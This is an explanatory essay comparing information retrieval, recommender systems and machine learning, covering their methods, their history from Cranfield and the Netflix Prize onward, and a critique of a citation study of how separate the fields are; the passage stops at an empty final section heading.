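# Machine learning, information retrieval and recommender systems: separate research fields and the lessons they share

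## What do search, recommendation and machine learning researchers each study?

Information retrieval, recommender systems and machine learning are neighbouring research fields in computer science that together supply most of the methods that determine what people read online. Researchers in information retrieval, the field behind search engines, study how to find the items in a large collection that meet a person's information need. Recommender systems researchers study how to select and order items for a person who has not typed a query, based mostly on past behaviour, as in social media feeds and the front pages of video services. Machine learning is the most general of the three fields. Its researchers study how to fit a function to examples instead of writing the rules by hand, and their methods produced large language models, the systems behind chatbots. The fields have different origins,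 and each has a standard problem that its researchers turn to first.

An example makes the differences between the fields easier to see. A river has burst its banks overnight, and a woman who lives nearby wants to know which roads are closed and whether the water is still rising. She might type a few words into a search engine, open a news app and look at whatever it shows her, or ask a chatbot.

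### Search: ranking documents for a query

The standard task in information retrieval is ad hoc retrieval, in which a user poses a query and the system returns an ordered set of documents from a collection (Jurafsky and Martin, *Speech and Language Processing*, 2026). The system computes a score, score(q, d), for each query and document pair and sorts the documents by it. The score estimates relevance, which is how well a person would judge the document to meet the need behind the query.

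A query can fail to show what the searcher needs. *Evaluation in information retrieval* (2009), a chapter of the textbook by Manning, Raghavan and Schütze, gives the example of someone who types "python" and may be interested in either the snake or the programming language. If the woman by the river types "river flood", a page about a flood in 1953 contains both words but is useless to her. She wants the bulletin headed "Mill Lane closed, water to peak at noon", which may contain neither word.

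Older search methods score documents by the words they share with the query, so they can miss relevant documents that use different words. The classic scheme gives each word a weight of log₁₀(N/df), where N is the number of documents in the collection and df is the number that contain the word, and multiplies it by a measure of how often the word occurs in the document being scored. In a collection of a million pages, a town's name that appears on 100 pages has weight 4, "flood" on 10,000 pages has weight 2, and a word on every page has weight 0. Newer systems use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network computes from a text. Two texts with similar meanings can have similar embeddings even when they share no words.

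Search researchers measure success by agreement with human judges. They assemble a test collection, which consists of a fixed set of documents, a set of queries with the information needs behind them (usually at least fifty), and people's judgements of which documents are relevant to each need. Precision is the share of returned documents that are relevant. Recall is the share of all relevant documents that the system returned. If a system returns ten pages, six of them relevant, and the collection holds twelve relevant pages, precision is 0.6 and recall is 0.5. Accuracy, the fraction of correct classifications that machine learning researchers often report, is unsuitable for search. According to the textbook chapter, more than 99.9% of documents are normally irrelevant to a given query, so a system that returned nothing would have near-perfect accuracy.

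### Recommendation: filling in a table of people and items

The news app has no query to work from. Castells and Jannach (2023), in *Recommender Systems*, describe how researchers in the 1990s treated this as a problem of filling in a table. Each row is a user, each column is an item, and each cell holds that user's rating of the item, though most cells are empty. The task is to learn a function f(u, i) that predicts user u's rating of item i, and then to recommend the items with the highest predicted ratings. The table below uses the numbers from their worked example, but with news articles as the items.

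| | Council budget | Football | Weather | Film review | Flood bulletin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader 1 | 3 | 4 | 3 | ? | ? |
| Reader 2 | | 4 | 3 | | 5 |
| Reader 3 | | 1 | 3 | 1 | |
| Reader 4 | 4 | | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Reader 5 | 3 | | 3 | 2 | |

Collaborative filtering predicts what one person will like from the behaviour of people with similar records. Its oldest form first computes how similar Reader 1's row is to every other row. With the cosine measure, and blanks counted as zero, Reader 2 scores 0.61 and Reader 4 scores 0.58. It then averages the other readers' ratings, giving more weight to the more similar readers. For the flood bulletin, that is (0.61 × 5 + 0.58 × 3) / (0.61 + 0.58), or about 4.0. The same calculation gives about 1.6 for the film review, so the app puts the flood bulletin first. The method is very convenient because it doesn't use the text of the articles, but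 this is a serious weakness for news, since a bulletin posted ten minutes ago has no ratings. Working systems therefore also use content-based methods, which compare a new article's text or topic with what the reader liked before.

Few people rate news articles or most other things, so most current research uses implicit feedback, which is behaviour treated as a sign of preference, such as clicks, watch time or returning the next day. The table then holds a 1 where a reader opened an article and a blank everywhere else. A blank may mean that the reader disliked the article or never saw it. The goal has also changed, from predicting ratings to producing a good short list. *Decision-Oriented Recommendation Reranking* (2026) uses the now common formulation of ranking candidates by how likely each is to be the user's next interaction. By that standard, the app succeeds if the article the woman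 opens next was near the top of its list, whether or not she found out which roads are closed.

### Machine learning: fitting a function to data

A machine learning researcher could put either of these problems in the same form. The researcher starts with N examples, each an input x with a known answer y, and chooses a family of candidate functions and a loss ℓ that measures how far a prediction f(x) is from y. Training means searching the family for the f that minimizes the average loss, (1/N) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ), usually with a penalty for needless complexity. Training has succeeded if the loss is low on examples held back from it.

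*DRanker* (Khokher, Nemirovsky and colleagues, 2026) frames recommendation this way for the Disney+ homepage. The input is a viewer's history and a candidate title, y is 1 if the viewer engaged with the title and 0 if not, and the model outputs a probability p. The loss is −ln p when y is 1 and −ln(1 − p) when y is 0. In the flood example, if a model gives a probability of 0.9 that the woman opens the bulletin, the loss is 0.11 if she opens it and 2.30 if she scrolls past. The loss for a confident mistake is therefore about twenty times the loss for an equally confident correct prediction.

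A machine learning problem doesn't have to involve human behaviour. The inputs could be X-ray images and the answers diagnoses. Castells and Jannach consider recommendation an unusual machine learning problem because human behaviour is both the input and the thing to predict, and the recommender is partly meant to change that behaviour.

### One researcher's map of the borders

Yang's short opinion piece, *Information Retrieval and Its Sister Disciplines* (2019), charts the fields around information retrieval. Solid lines connect fields when one is a special case of the other or becomes the other under different conditions, and dashed lines connect fields that overlap. The only true difference Yang found between search and recommendation is that search has a query and recommendation does not. Both train on the histories of many other users, rank and personalise their results, and aim for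 user clicks and engagement.

The chart distinguishes information retrieval from artificial intelligence by the role of the user. Information retrieval always has a human user, who usually drives the whole process, whereas AI could be "humanless", as in a smart bulb or a self-driving car. Natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language, differs mainly in placing more emphasis on meaning. The chart reflects one person's view, and its examples of AI predate the chatbots that now have hundreds of millions of users.

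The one difference Yang allows between search and recommendation, the query, seems more important than it looks on a chart. An outside judge can use a query to assess results, for example by deciding whether a page says which roads are closed. It is much harder for an outsider to decide what someone opening an app would have wanted to find, so recommendation researchers rely on the user's behaviour instead. Castells and Jannach add that recommenders more often push items at people, while search engines respond to requests.

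### How a large ranking system works

The single scoring function that all three formulations suggest would be too slow for a large service to run on every item. *E2E-GRec* (2025) considers catalogues that run to billions of items, and the page has to load at once. Systems therefore work in stages, each with fewer candidates and a more elaborate model than the one before. *Denoising Neural Reranker for Recommender Systems* (2025) presents this as a way to balance accuracy against response time. Google's *Recommendation systems overview* names the stages as candidate generation, scoring and re-ranking. Search engines can do much the same, with a fast word-matching pass over the collection and then a slower neural model for the top few documents.

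Candidate selection takes little compute because it processes users and items separately. One network turns every item into a vector in advance, another turns the user into a vector, and the system picks the items whose vectors are closest to the user's. According to *OneMall* (2026), which describes the shopping recommender at the Chinese video company Kuaishou, this separation prevents the model from using facts that relate the user to a particular item, such as whether the user recently clicked on other items with the same tag. The scoring model can use these facts, and it predicts much better as a result.

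But the scoring model can only rank the items that the first stage selects. *Decision4Rec* (2026) reports that when a trained recommender shortlisted 30 items, the list included the item the user chose next for only 11.9 to 23.4% of users, depending on the domain. For the other users, reordering the list could not have put that item first.

The later stages are easiest to follow in a live system, such as the "For You" feed of the social network X, which has released its code (X, 2026). The program gathers recent posts from accounts the user follows and adds others from a similarity search across the whole network. It drops duplicates, old posts and blocked authors. A neural network then predicts the probability of each of fifteen actions, from liking and replying to blocking and reporting, and the post's score is a weighted sum of those probabilities. Next, the program lowers the scores of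 authors who appear repeatedly, so that one person does not fill the feed. This is effectively re-ranking, and a similar rule in a news app would stop ten versions of the flood story from filling the screen. Other systems also use re-ranking to improve fairness and sell advertising. Finally, the program takes the top posts and removes any that are spam, violent or already deleted.

The system then logs the results. At Kuaishou, every item shown to a user becomes a training example, which records the features the system had at the time and what the user did. The feed ranker at the shopping site Taobao scores hundreds of candidates per request, and *From Waste to Discovery* (2026) describes an addition that saves the 200 highest-scoring candidates that no user saw. The system has predicted scores for these items but no user responses.

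Retraining lets users' choices affect later rankings, and this can happen quickly. Khokher and colleagues build training data every day from several months of viewing, with hundreds of millions of examples, and retrain their model frequently during the week. On such a schedule, what the woman opens on the morning of the flood could affect what the app ranks highly a few days later.

### Language models, reward models and retrieval

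A language model takes a stretch of text and gives a probability for every possible next token, which may be a whole word or part of one. It writes by picking a token, adding it to the text and repeating the process. Jurafsky and Martin explain in the opening chapter of their textbook that, during pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next token across an enormous body of text. After each wrong prediction, the training program adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the right token more likely. This is the same loss-minimising method as before, with the advantage that the text itself supplies the right answers. A second stage, instruction tuning, continues the training on examples of instructions with good responses, because a model that has only been pretrained may respond to a request with another request.

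Helpfulness is harder to put into a formula. Nathan Lambert's lecture *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* explains that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is used because people can easily judge many goals that nobody can write down as an exact reward. People compare two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. A reward model learns from these choices to score a language model's answers. Its usual training loss rewards it for giving the chosen answer a higher score than the rejected one. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

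The judgements only compare answers, so the chosen answer can be false, as in a pair that Jurafsky and Martin reprint on whether ketchup counts as a smoothie. Such data still seems to help as long as the chosen answer is better than the other. For mathematics and similar tasks, later training need not depend on opinion, because developers can reward a model for answers that a program verifies as correct.

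None of this training would tell a chatbot about last night's flood, because the training data was collected before it happened. Retrieval-augmented generation addresses this by having the language model answer from documents that a search step has fetched. The basic version retrieves the passages most relevant to the question, puts them into the prompt along with the question, and runs the model on the result. In more elaborate versions, the system also decides when and where to search. The woman who asks the chatbot which roads are closed is then relying on a search engine, even though she hasn't typed a query into one.

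### Selection, response, training data

Search engines, news apps and chatbots can all learn from how people respond to their output. The system selects some output, a person responds, and the response becomes training data for a later version of the system. For a search engine, the response is a click on a result. For a news app, it is opening an article or scrolling past it, and for a chatbot, it is a choice between two answers. The chatbot fits this pattern least well, because the person choosing is often a paid rater who isn't coping with too much information, another language model sometimes replaces the rater, and most of the model's knowledge comes from text that people wrote for other purposes. Even so, raters can only choose between the answers they are shown, just as readers can only open articles that reached the app's front page.

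## How did the three fields come to be separate?

### Retrieval came out of libraries

Information retrieval began as a library problem. By the 1950s scientific papers were so numerous and specialised that the subject schemes librarians used to file them were too coarse and rigid. The American computer scientist Calvin Mooers had named the field in a paper to a computing meeting in March 1950, according to *1959*, a post by the British Computer Society's retrieval group (BCS IRSG). Karen Spärck Jones (2003), in *Document retrieval*, reduced the field's main contribution to two ideas, taking a document's words as they stand and counting them. Cataloguers in the 1950s instead started from a scheme of subjects drawn up in advance and decided where each paper belonged in it.

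Harman (2019), in *Information Retrieval*, calls the quarrels that followed "indexing wars". Cyril Cleverdon, the librarian of the College of Aeronautics at Cranfield in England, tried to settle them by testing rival indexing methods on a fixed set of papers and questions. In the second round of tests, which ended in 1966, single words taken from the papers beat the indexing languages that experts had designed, a result Cleverdon had not expected. Because of the Cranfield tests, researchers in the field also came to distrust good arguments that nobody had tested. Spärck Jones (1988), in *A look back and a look forward*, recalled learning from the same data that "plausible arguments are not enough".

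In the United States, Gerard Salton's group, first at Harvard and then at Cornell, spent thirty years on SMART, an experimental system that ranked documents by weighting the words in them. Harman worked in the group in the 1960s, when it expected ranking to transform search within a few years. When she returned to the field in the mid-1980s, she found that researchers working on ranking had become marginal and that commercial services still used Boolean retrieval, which returns every document that satisfies a condition such as "flood AND road", without ranking them.

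One of the most durable ideas of those years, giving rare words more weight in a search, came out of a failed project. Spärck Jones spent about ten years trying to make a computer build a thesaurus by grouping words that tend to occur in the same documents, so that a search for one word would also match related words. This worked on the smaller Cranfield collection but helped much less on others, and she found it very hard to discover why. She had meanwhile studied how words are distributed, partly because plain word matching was the baseline she had to beat, and noticed that weighting rare words more heavily took little computation and helped on different collections. Her 1972 paper is the origin of the weight log₁₀(N/df).

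In 1976 she and Stephen Robertson extended the idea to use a searcher's reactions. Let N be the number of documents, n the number that contain a word, R the number the searcher has marked as relevant, and r the number of those that contain the word. The word's weight becomes

log₁₀ [ (r + 0.5)(N − n − R + r + 0.5) / ((R − r + 0.5)(n − r + 0.5)) ]

This formula compares the odds that a relevant document contains the word with the odds that any other document does. The 0.5s prevent division by zero. In a collection of a million pages with "flood" on 10,000 of them, "flood" has a weight of 2.0 before the searcher marks any pages as relevant, the same as the older weight. If she marks ten pages and eight contain "flood", the weight rises to 2.5. If only one does, it drops to 1.2. Machine learning researchers would call this a small classifier trained on the searcher's judgements, but few of them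 were reading about it.

The natural venue for such work was the field's main conference, run every year since 1978 by SIGIR, the retrieval group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM). When Spärck Jones received the group's award there in 1988, she said that critics could fairly see researchers like her as "an in-group engaged in splitting formula hairs". The experiments were small, the theory was hard to follow and the gains were marginal, so the big search services had carried on without using the research. Retrieval research was therefore cut off from commercial search well before anyone could blame artificial intelligence researchers for ignoring it. Spärck Jones herself had moved back to language processing around 1980 because it was livelier.

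### Artificial intelligence chose reasoning

Researchers in artificial intelligence were working on a different problem. In *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in Information Retrieval*, Spärck Jones (1991) wrote that the field then saw its work as using computers for tasks that require reasoning on knowledge of the world. Her example is a traveller who asks which platform the London train leaves from. A helpful clerk says that the 11.30 is cancelled because of a derailment at Hitchin, and that the 12.30 will probably be cancelled too. To answer like that, a program would need a great deal of knowledge that people normally leave unsaid, including that people who ask about a train usually want the next one and that derailments block lines for a long time.

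The standard method was to write such knowledge down as explicit facts and rules and have the program draw inferences from them. By 1990 this method had produced some commercially useful "expert systems", such as one the computer maker DEC used to configure its machines. Artificial intelligence had its own meetings, including an international conference from 1969 and an American one from 1980. Machine learning grew up partly within this field, with a first workshop at Carnegie Mellon University in 1980, and partly among researchers on neural networks, who in 1987 started the conference now called NeurIPS. Machine learning was still a minority interest in the 1980s. The people Spärck Jones argued with mostly wanted to write knowledge down, and would have been surprised that a later generation used statistics to extract it from text.

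Spärck Jones's best-known opponent, Yorick Wilks, came from the same small institute, the Cambridge Language Research Unit, which he describes in his memoir *On Whose Shoulders?* (Wilks, 2008). Its researchers, led by the philosopher Margaret Masterman, worked on machine translation, artificial intelligence and retrieval at the same time. Spärck Jones wrote a thesis there on grouping words by meaning, for use in translation, then built a second career in retrieval on essentially the same algorithms. Artificial intelligence and retrieval had common origins, at least in Cambridge, and a disagreement about method divided them.

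### The case against the knowledge base

The disagreement was sharpest when enthusiasts proposed that artificial intelligence should take over retrieval. They argued that people who search want answers and settle for documents only because machines can't supply answers. A proper system would extract the facts from all the papers, store them in a knowledge base and reason over them. In a lecture at the British Library in November 1989, published as *Retrieving information or answering questions?* (1990), Spärck Jones tested this proposal on an invented medical question, whether tungsten deficiency causes "Snodgrass' disease". The proposed system would store the facts that tungsten is a mineral, that metabolism carries minerals from food to blood and that the disease upsets the liver's handling of minerals. From these it would infer that the deficiency is a symptom of the disease and not a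 cause.

Her 1991 article considers four versions of the proposal, each requiring less of the machine than the last. In the strongest, the knowledge base replaces the documents. She argues that even if someone could build it, translating a text into logical formulas would lose some of its content, because the author's choice and order of words are part of what a reader learns from it. She had made this point most sharply in a 1990 symposium paper, *What exactly should we look to AI, and NLP especially, for?* (Spärck Jones), where she called the plan "a logical error, not a practical folly".

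A more cautious designer keeps the documents and uses the knowledge base to point to them. Spärck Jones argued that such a system's answers will be partial, and that users cannot see what in the documents supports them. Users will have to open the documents to check, so it is unclear what the system's reasoning has gained. It is also hard to link formal expressions to ordinary prose precisely enough to tell one paper from another on the same subject.

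The third version drops the shared knowledge base and has the machine write a separate logical description of each document, containing propositions about, for example, livers and tungsten. Spärck Jones pointed out that this reinvents the elaborate subject headings that human indexers used to write by hand. She admitted that the available experiments were not ideal, but they gave no material evidence that such headings beat good word matching with weights. In the weakest version, the machine only picks out useful compound terms, such as recognising that "metabolism within the liver" is about liver metabolism. She had worked on this and thought it worth trying, but it needed only some grammar and a dictionary, with no reasoning about the world.

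All four rested on a claim about what searchers want. Advocates of question answering assumed that searchers want to find out something. Spärck Jones replied that they more often want to find out *about* something, by reading what people have said on a subject that the searchers themselves can name only vaguely. If the need is vague and the index is only a rough guide to the documents, a precise inference engine has no precise input. Many information tasks are "properly shallow" even when people do them. A scientist who skims new papers for interesting-looking words is using a sensible method, and a machine that understood every sentence might do no better.

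As an alternative, she wanted a large, redundant network of words, linked wherever they occur together in any text the system holds, because people phrase the same thing in many ways. For example, someone who searches a library catalogue for "haematology" and gets hundreds of titles could narrow the search with terms from those books' subject headings. She called this device, with some irony, an unintelligent "wordmaster", in contrast to the intelligent library that her opponents promised. She readily accepted artificial intelligence for narrow jobs, such as a program that turned untidy banking telexes into database records, which worked because those telexes contain only a few kinds of information.

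### Wilks's reply

A decade later, she reversed the direction of the advice. In *Information Retrieval and Artificial Intelligence*, published in one of the main artificial intelligence journals, Spärck Jones (1999) defended retrieval's weak and redundant ways of representing text. She argued that they might be useful for other information tasks, and more widely in artificial intelligence.

Wilks answered in 2004 that the classic retrieval experiments used very long queries, while people searching the web typically typed two highly ambiguous words, so evidence that counting words was enough for long queries did not necessarily apply to short ones. He also noted that language processing had gone back to statistics, and that it was no longer clear which techniques counted as "representing" meaning. Most pointedly, he observed that retrieval researchers were now using "language models" and describing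 search as a kind of "translation". Both ideas came from work on speech and language, so the borrowing was roughly the reverse of what Spärck Jones had recommended.

The language models he meant were tiny by present standards. Such a model scores a document by the probability that someone drawing words at random from the document would produce the query. If "flood" makes up 3% of a document's words and "road" 2%, the document scores 0.03 × 0.02, or 0.0006, for the query "flood road". In practice, each probability also includes a little of the word's frequency in the whole collection, so that a document lacking one query word doesn't score zero. Spärck Jones had herself said that the method came from speech recognition, where it was first established, and reported that it did about as well in tests as the best of the older models.

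Wilks was right about the traffic, I think it is fair to say on this evidence, but the goods were of the kind she favoured.<br>

Speech and translation researchers had succeeded by counting words in large bodies of text, after decades of writing down knowledge by hand, which had not scaled. Wilks had written papers criticising CANDIDE, IBM's statistical translation system, and compared it to the folk-tale traveller who makes soup from a stone and the ingredients he persuades his hosts to add. By 2008 he no longer stood by the criticism, and said that IBM "was of course right".

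### What large language models changed

Large language models have made most of what Spärck Jones said about feasibility out of date. She thought it quite unrealistic, outside specialised subjects, to replace the librarian who talks to a reader, works out what he needs and plans the search. Chatbots now hold that conversation on almost any subject. She closed her article with a parts database that records each item's type, weight and colour, and a user who asks whether Smith supplies brass screws. A plain "no" would mislead him because the database doesn't record materials, and she could not see how to give a machine enough general knowledge to explain this. A current language model can easily explain it if given the column names.

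Spärck Jones was also too pessimistic about relating different kinds of material. She doubted that one system could usefully relate things as different as a patient record, a private message and a library catalogue, because no common formal language would fit them all. Embeddings represent all three in the same numerical space without anyone having to design such a language.

Spärck Jones's defence of shallow processing lasted nearly thirty years, but it has since fared worse than she would have expected. In 2019 BERT, a neural language model from Google, ranked passages far better than word matching did on a large set of real queries, and Google said it would use the model on about one in ten English-language searches in the United States. She is still right that deeper processing takes more computation, which is why large systems rank in stages. As late as 2021, a word-counting formula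 descended from the one she and Robertson published in 1976 beat many neural search models on subjects they had not been trained on, though newer models have since passed it.

Her argument about lost meaning is harder to judge, because she was attacking the translation of documents into logic, and language models are not built that way. They learn from the words themselves and from which words occur together, which is much closer to her wordmaster than to her opponents' knowledge base. But a trained model resembles the knowledge base in one respect that bothered her: its answers are detached from the documents behind them. She said in 1989 that users would then need a way into the documents to interpret and verify the answer. Retrieval-augmented generation with links to its sources is one way to provide this.

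The distinction between finding out something and finding out about something also survives, in a weaker form. The woman by the river who wants to know which roads are closed has a question with an answer. If she wonders a month later whether to sell the house, she needs to read about flooding, and doesn't yet know whether her question concerns insurance, river defences or the climate. A chatbot can write her a decent overview, which no system of 1989 could have done, so the distinction no longer marks a limit on what machines can do. But an overview still differs from an answer about road closures, because the chatbot selects which views to include and how to word them, and she may never learn what it left out.

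One concern Spärck Jones raised in the lecture is still especially relevant. She worried that designers of interactive systems would have to settle for a user saying "I liked what I got (and I'm not worried about what I didn't)". She said this satisfaction is little evidence of whether the system found the relevant material, and little help in improving it.

### Recommendation started with crowded inboxes

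The first recommender systems came from outside this dispute. In 1992 David Goldberg and colleagues at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto described Tapestry, an experimental mail system for people who received more electronic documents than they could read. Readers could attach comments to a message, and others could write filters that used those reactions, for instance to show only the newsgroup messages that a particular colleague had replied to. The group called this collaborative filtering. Users had to specify whose reactions to use, so the system suited an office where people knew whose judgement to trust.

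GroupLens, which Paul Resnick, John Riedl and colleagues presented in 1994, removed that requirement. Readers of Usenet, a worldwide system of discussion groups, rated articles from 1 to 5, and a program predicted a reader's ratings from those of similar readers, as in the news app example. It measured similarity as the correlation between two people's ratings of the articles both had rated, so a harsh rater and a generous one could still count as similar if they preferred the same articles. The predicted rating was the reader's own average plus a correlation-weighted average of how far other people's ratings of the article were above or below their own averages. Suppose a reader's average is 3. Someone whose ratings correlate with hers at 0.5 rated an article 2 points above their own average, and someone with a correlation of −0.5 rated it 1 point below theirs. The prediction is 3 + (0.5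 × 2 + (−0.5) × (−1)) / (0.5 + 0.5), or 4.5. The second person's low rating raises the prediction because the negative correlation means that their tastes tend to be the opposite of hers.

Ringo, by Upendra Shardanand and Pattie Maes at the MIT Media Lab, did something similar for music in 1995, using people's ratings of artists on a seven-point scale.

These systems asked people for their opinions, whereas a retrieval system of the time compared a query with the words in a document, which doesn't help in judging whether a newsgroup post is good or a song is worth hearing. Their builders saw themselves as automating word of mouth, and they published where people studied how computers help groups communicate. GroupLens appeared at a conference on computer-supported cooperative work and Ringo at CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction. Retrieval researchers noticed the overlap.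 In the magazine issue that carried the Tapestry article, Nicholas Belkin and Bruce Croft, both from retrieval, asked whether filtering and retrieval were "two sides of the same coin", and they thought the two had a great deal in common.

### The Netflix Prize

In October 2006 Netflix, which then rented DVDs by post, offered a million dollars to anyone who could predict its customers' film ratings 10% more accurately than its own program, Cinematch. It released just over 100 million ratings that about 480,000 customers had given to 17,770 films. Contestants predicted ratings that Netflix had kept back, and were scored by root mean squared error, which is the square root of the average squared error. For example, errors of 0.5, 1 and 1 star give √((0.25 + 1 + 1)/3), or 0.87. Cinematch scored 0.9525 on the final test, so the target was 0.8572.

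GroupLens had predicted ratings, and researchers had compared prediction methods on fixed data since the late 1990s. The Netflix Prize made predicting ratings on fixed data the dominant version of the recommendation problem. It offered a huge public data set and a single number to improve, and contestants didn't need users, an interface or a particular interest in films. This suited machine learning researchers well, and many of them took part.

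Matrix factorisation helped the contestants most. It gives each customer and each film a short list of numbers, learned from the ratings, and predicts a rating from how well the two lists match. With two numbers each, a customer might have (1.2, −0.5) and a film (0.8, 0.4). Multiplying the corresponding numbers and adding the results gives 0.96 − 0.20, or 0.76. If the average rating is 3.6, the customer tends to rate 0.2 below average and the film tends to get 0.3 above it, then the predicted rating is 3.6 − 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.76, or about 4.5. Nobody assigns meanings to the numbers, but some turn out to separate, say, action films from romances.

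BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos, a merger of several teams, won the Netflix Prize in 2009 with an error of 0.8567, a 10.06% improvement. A rival team matched the score but submitted twenty minutes later. Netflix never put the full winning entry into service. Two of its engineers, Xavier Amatriain and Justin Basilico, explained in a 2012 blog post that the extra accuracy did not seem to justify the engineering effort. For the 2007 progress prize, one team had spent more than 2,000 hours combining 107 algorithms, and Netflix had already adopted two of them, matrix factorisation and a type of neural network. By the time the contest ended, Netflix was also moving to streaming, where it could see what people played and when they stopped, and predicted star ratings mattered less.

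Some of the original community had objected early on. In 2006 Sean McNee, John Riedl and Joseph Konstan, of the GroupLens group at the University of Minnesota, argued at CHI that the pursuit of accuracy was harming recommender systems. Their example was a travel recommender that could score well by suggesting places the user had already visited. The following year the ACM held its first conference on recommender systems, RecSys, in Minneapolis, where GroupLens was based. By then the field included researchers from human-computer interaction, who studied whether recommendations helped people, and many newcomers from machine learning, who were competing on a leaderboard. RecSys gave them a place to meet and less reason to attend other fields' conferences.

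### Traffic across the borders

The fields always shared some people and papers. Text classification, the task of sorting documents into categories, belonged to both retrieval and machine learning. In 1961 M. E. Maron, one of the founders of probabilistic retrieval, published an early version of what machine learning textbooks now call the naive Bayes classifier. In a 1994 SIGIR paper, David Lewis and William Gale introduced a method that became standard in machine learning, which trains a classifier with fewer labelled examples by asking people to label only the documents it classifies with the least certainty. Lewis and Spärck Jones (1996), in *Natural language processing for information retrieval*, reviewed what language processing could offer search. They found that simple statistical techniques could still be effective, but saw new opportunities because people could now search the full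 text of documents, while earlier systems had often held only titles and abstracts.

Search engines produced another shared problem, called learning to rank. A modern engine has hundreds of facts about each page, from word matches to incoming links, and the problem is to decide how much each should count. RankNet, which Chris Burges and colleagues at Microsoft presented at a machine learning conference in 2005, learns this from pairs of pages. If the model scores two pages s₁ and s₂, it treats 1/(1 + e^−(s₁−s₂)) as the probability that the first is better. If the first page scores 2 points higher, that probability is 0.88. The loss is then 0.13 if human judges also prefer the first page and 2.13 if they prefer the second. Reward models for chatbots commonly use the same formula to compare answers instead of pages.

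Recommender systems research also overlapped with the other two fields. An influential 1999 paper from the GroupLens group on how to choose and weight similar users appeared at SIGIR, an information retrieval conference, and one of the neural methods that did well in the Netflix contest came from Geoffrey Hinton's machine learning group in Toronto.

The rivalry between retrieval and language processing eased for practical reasons. In 1992 Harman started TREC, a yearly series of shared experiments on collections much larger than earlier ones, and from 1999 it included a question-answering task that attracted language researchers. Spärck Jones credits TREC and the web with finally bringing statistical retrieval out of the laboratory. The builders of early web search engines had no investment in Boolean services and were open to ideas from computing research, so they adopted ranking quickly.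 By 2003 she could cite a working system that combined retrieval, translation and summarising, and used both grammatical analysis and word statistics. Researchers now had little reason to stay apart over whether to count words or reason about them, but SIGIR, RecSys and the machine learning conferences continued to meet separately.

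## How separate are they today, judged by who cites whom?

Citations give a rough measure of whether researchers ignore other fields. Separate conferences do not prove that they do, because anyone can read the papers. Raw citation counts are misleading because a large field has more papers to cite, so people who study citations compare the counts with those expected by chance.

The observed-to-expected citation ratio is the number of citations from one field to another, divided by the number expected if authors picked papers at random, given each field's size. Suppose one field's papers make 1,000 citations, and a second field receives 20% of all citations. By chance, 200 of the 1,000 would go to the second field. If only 60 do, the ratio is 60/200, or 0.3. A ratio of 1 matches chance. Most fields cite their own papers at a ratio well above 1 because researchers build on earlier work on the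 same problem, so the ratios between different fields are better evidence of separation.

### A count that includes retrieval

Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields*, calculated these ratios for 106,622 papers from 13 leading conferences between 2000 and 2024. They sorted the papers by conference into five groups: general artificial intelligence, computer vision, machine learning, language processing, and "the web and information retrieval", which consists of SIGIR and the web conference WWW.

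Web and retrieval papers cite their own group at about 4.4 times the expected rate, close to the figures for language processing (4.6) and vision (5.3). Machine learning papers cite each of the other groups at no more than 0.3 times the expected rate. The other groups cite machine learning much more often, and increasingly so. Between the first five years and the last five, the rate rose from 0.8 to 1.3 times the expected rate for vision papers and from 0.6 to 1.1 for language processing papers. The other groups therefore get methods from machine learning, but Li and colleagues suspect that machine learning draws on statistics instead of their work.

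Retrieval and language processing stay above 0.5 with each other throughout, meaning they cite each other at more than half the rate expected by chance. That is still well short of a close relationship, but it is higher than the rate at which machine learning cites either field.

Li and colleagues also report evidence that the fields are opening up. Most of the self-citation ratios fell over the period. The exception was vision, whose ratio rose from 4.1 to 6.2. The researchers also made embeddings of each paper's text and plotted them in two dimensions. The fields formed distinct patches in 2000 to 2009, but by 2020 to 2024 they had merged into one dense mass with blurred edges.

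This evidence is weaker than it looks. The steepest reported fall in the ratio, from 2.0 to 0.4, is in general artificial intelligence, where four of the five most-cited papers are about recognising images. Its conferences seem to have taken in many papers on other fields' topics, which would lower the ratio even if no specialist read more widely. The plotting method, t-SNE, keeps similar papers close together but doesn't preserve larger distances, and a plot with many more papers has fewer gaps anyway. Two fields can also work on the same topic, such as language models, while each cites its own papers about it.

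### Problems with the data

The biggest gap is in recommendation, because RecSys is not one of the 13 conferences. The field is now large, and *Beyond Collaborative Filtering* (2024) found about 5,000 publications from 2023 with a title word beginning "recommend", compared with 118 from 2002. Even without RecSys, three of the five most-cited papers in the web and retrieval group, including the top two, are about recommendation. Because the group mixes search and recommendation, its ratio of 4.4 doesn't show how often researchers in one cite the other.

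The table of paper counts also seems to contain a mistake. It lists 7,280 papers for the three language conferences and 23,025 for SIGIR and WWW. Over 25 years, the second figure would mean about 460 full papers a year at each of the two conferences, but SIGIR (2024) accepted 160. The first figure would mean fewer than 100 papers a year at each language conference, which is very low for meetings that now accept many hundreds. If the two numbers were swapped, SIGIR and WWW would average about 146 papers a year each, which is close to SIGIR's 2024 figure.

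The swapped counts are more likely a misprint in the table, which would leave the ratios unaffected, than an error in the calculation. If Li and colleagues used the swapped counts in the calculation, the self-citation ratios are badly wrong, because a field's own size enters the formula twice. Correcting the error would multiply retrieval's ratio by (23,025/7,280)², or about 10, giving about 44, and divide language processing's by the same amount, giving about 0.46. Language researchers would then be citing their own conferences at less than half the chance rate, which is hard to believe and contradicts the other counts below. The ratio for citations between retrieval and language processing is unaffected either way, because it depends on the product of the two counts, which is the same when they are swapped.

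Li and colleagues describe a baseline that accounts for how many citations each field makes and receives, but the equation they print uses numbers of papers instead. Vision papers are 27% of the sample, so the expected share of citations running from one vision paper to another is 0.27 × 0.27, or about 7%. A ratio of 5.3 means that the actual share is about 39%. Vision papers must therefore make at least that share of all recorded citations, although they are only 27% of the papers. This raises the ratio, as does any preference for citing their own field. Machine learning's ratios could be low partly because the database holds few of its papers' references.

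The database, OpenAlex, has trouble counting citations to machine learning papers because it treats a preprint and the conference version as separate works. Li and colleagues give two OpenAlex totals, 21,210 and 6,466 citations, for "Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 paper that introduced the network design behind current language models. Google Scholar has 206,819. Li and colleagues argue that undercounting rarely changes comparisons between fields, but this holds only if researchers in every field cite preprints about equally often.

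### A second count, without retrieval

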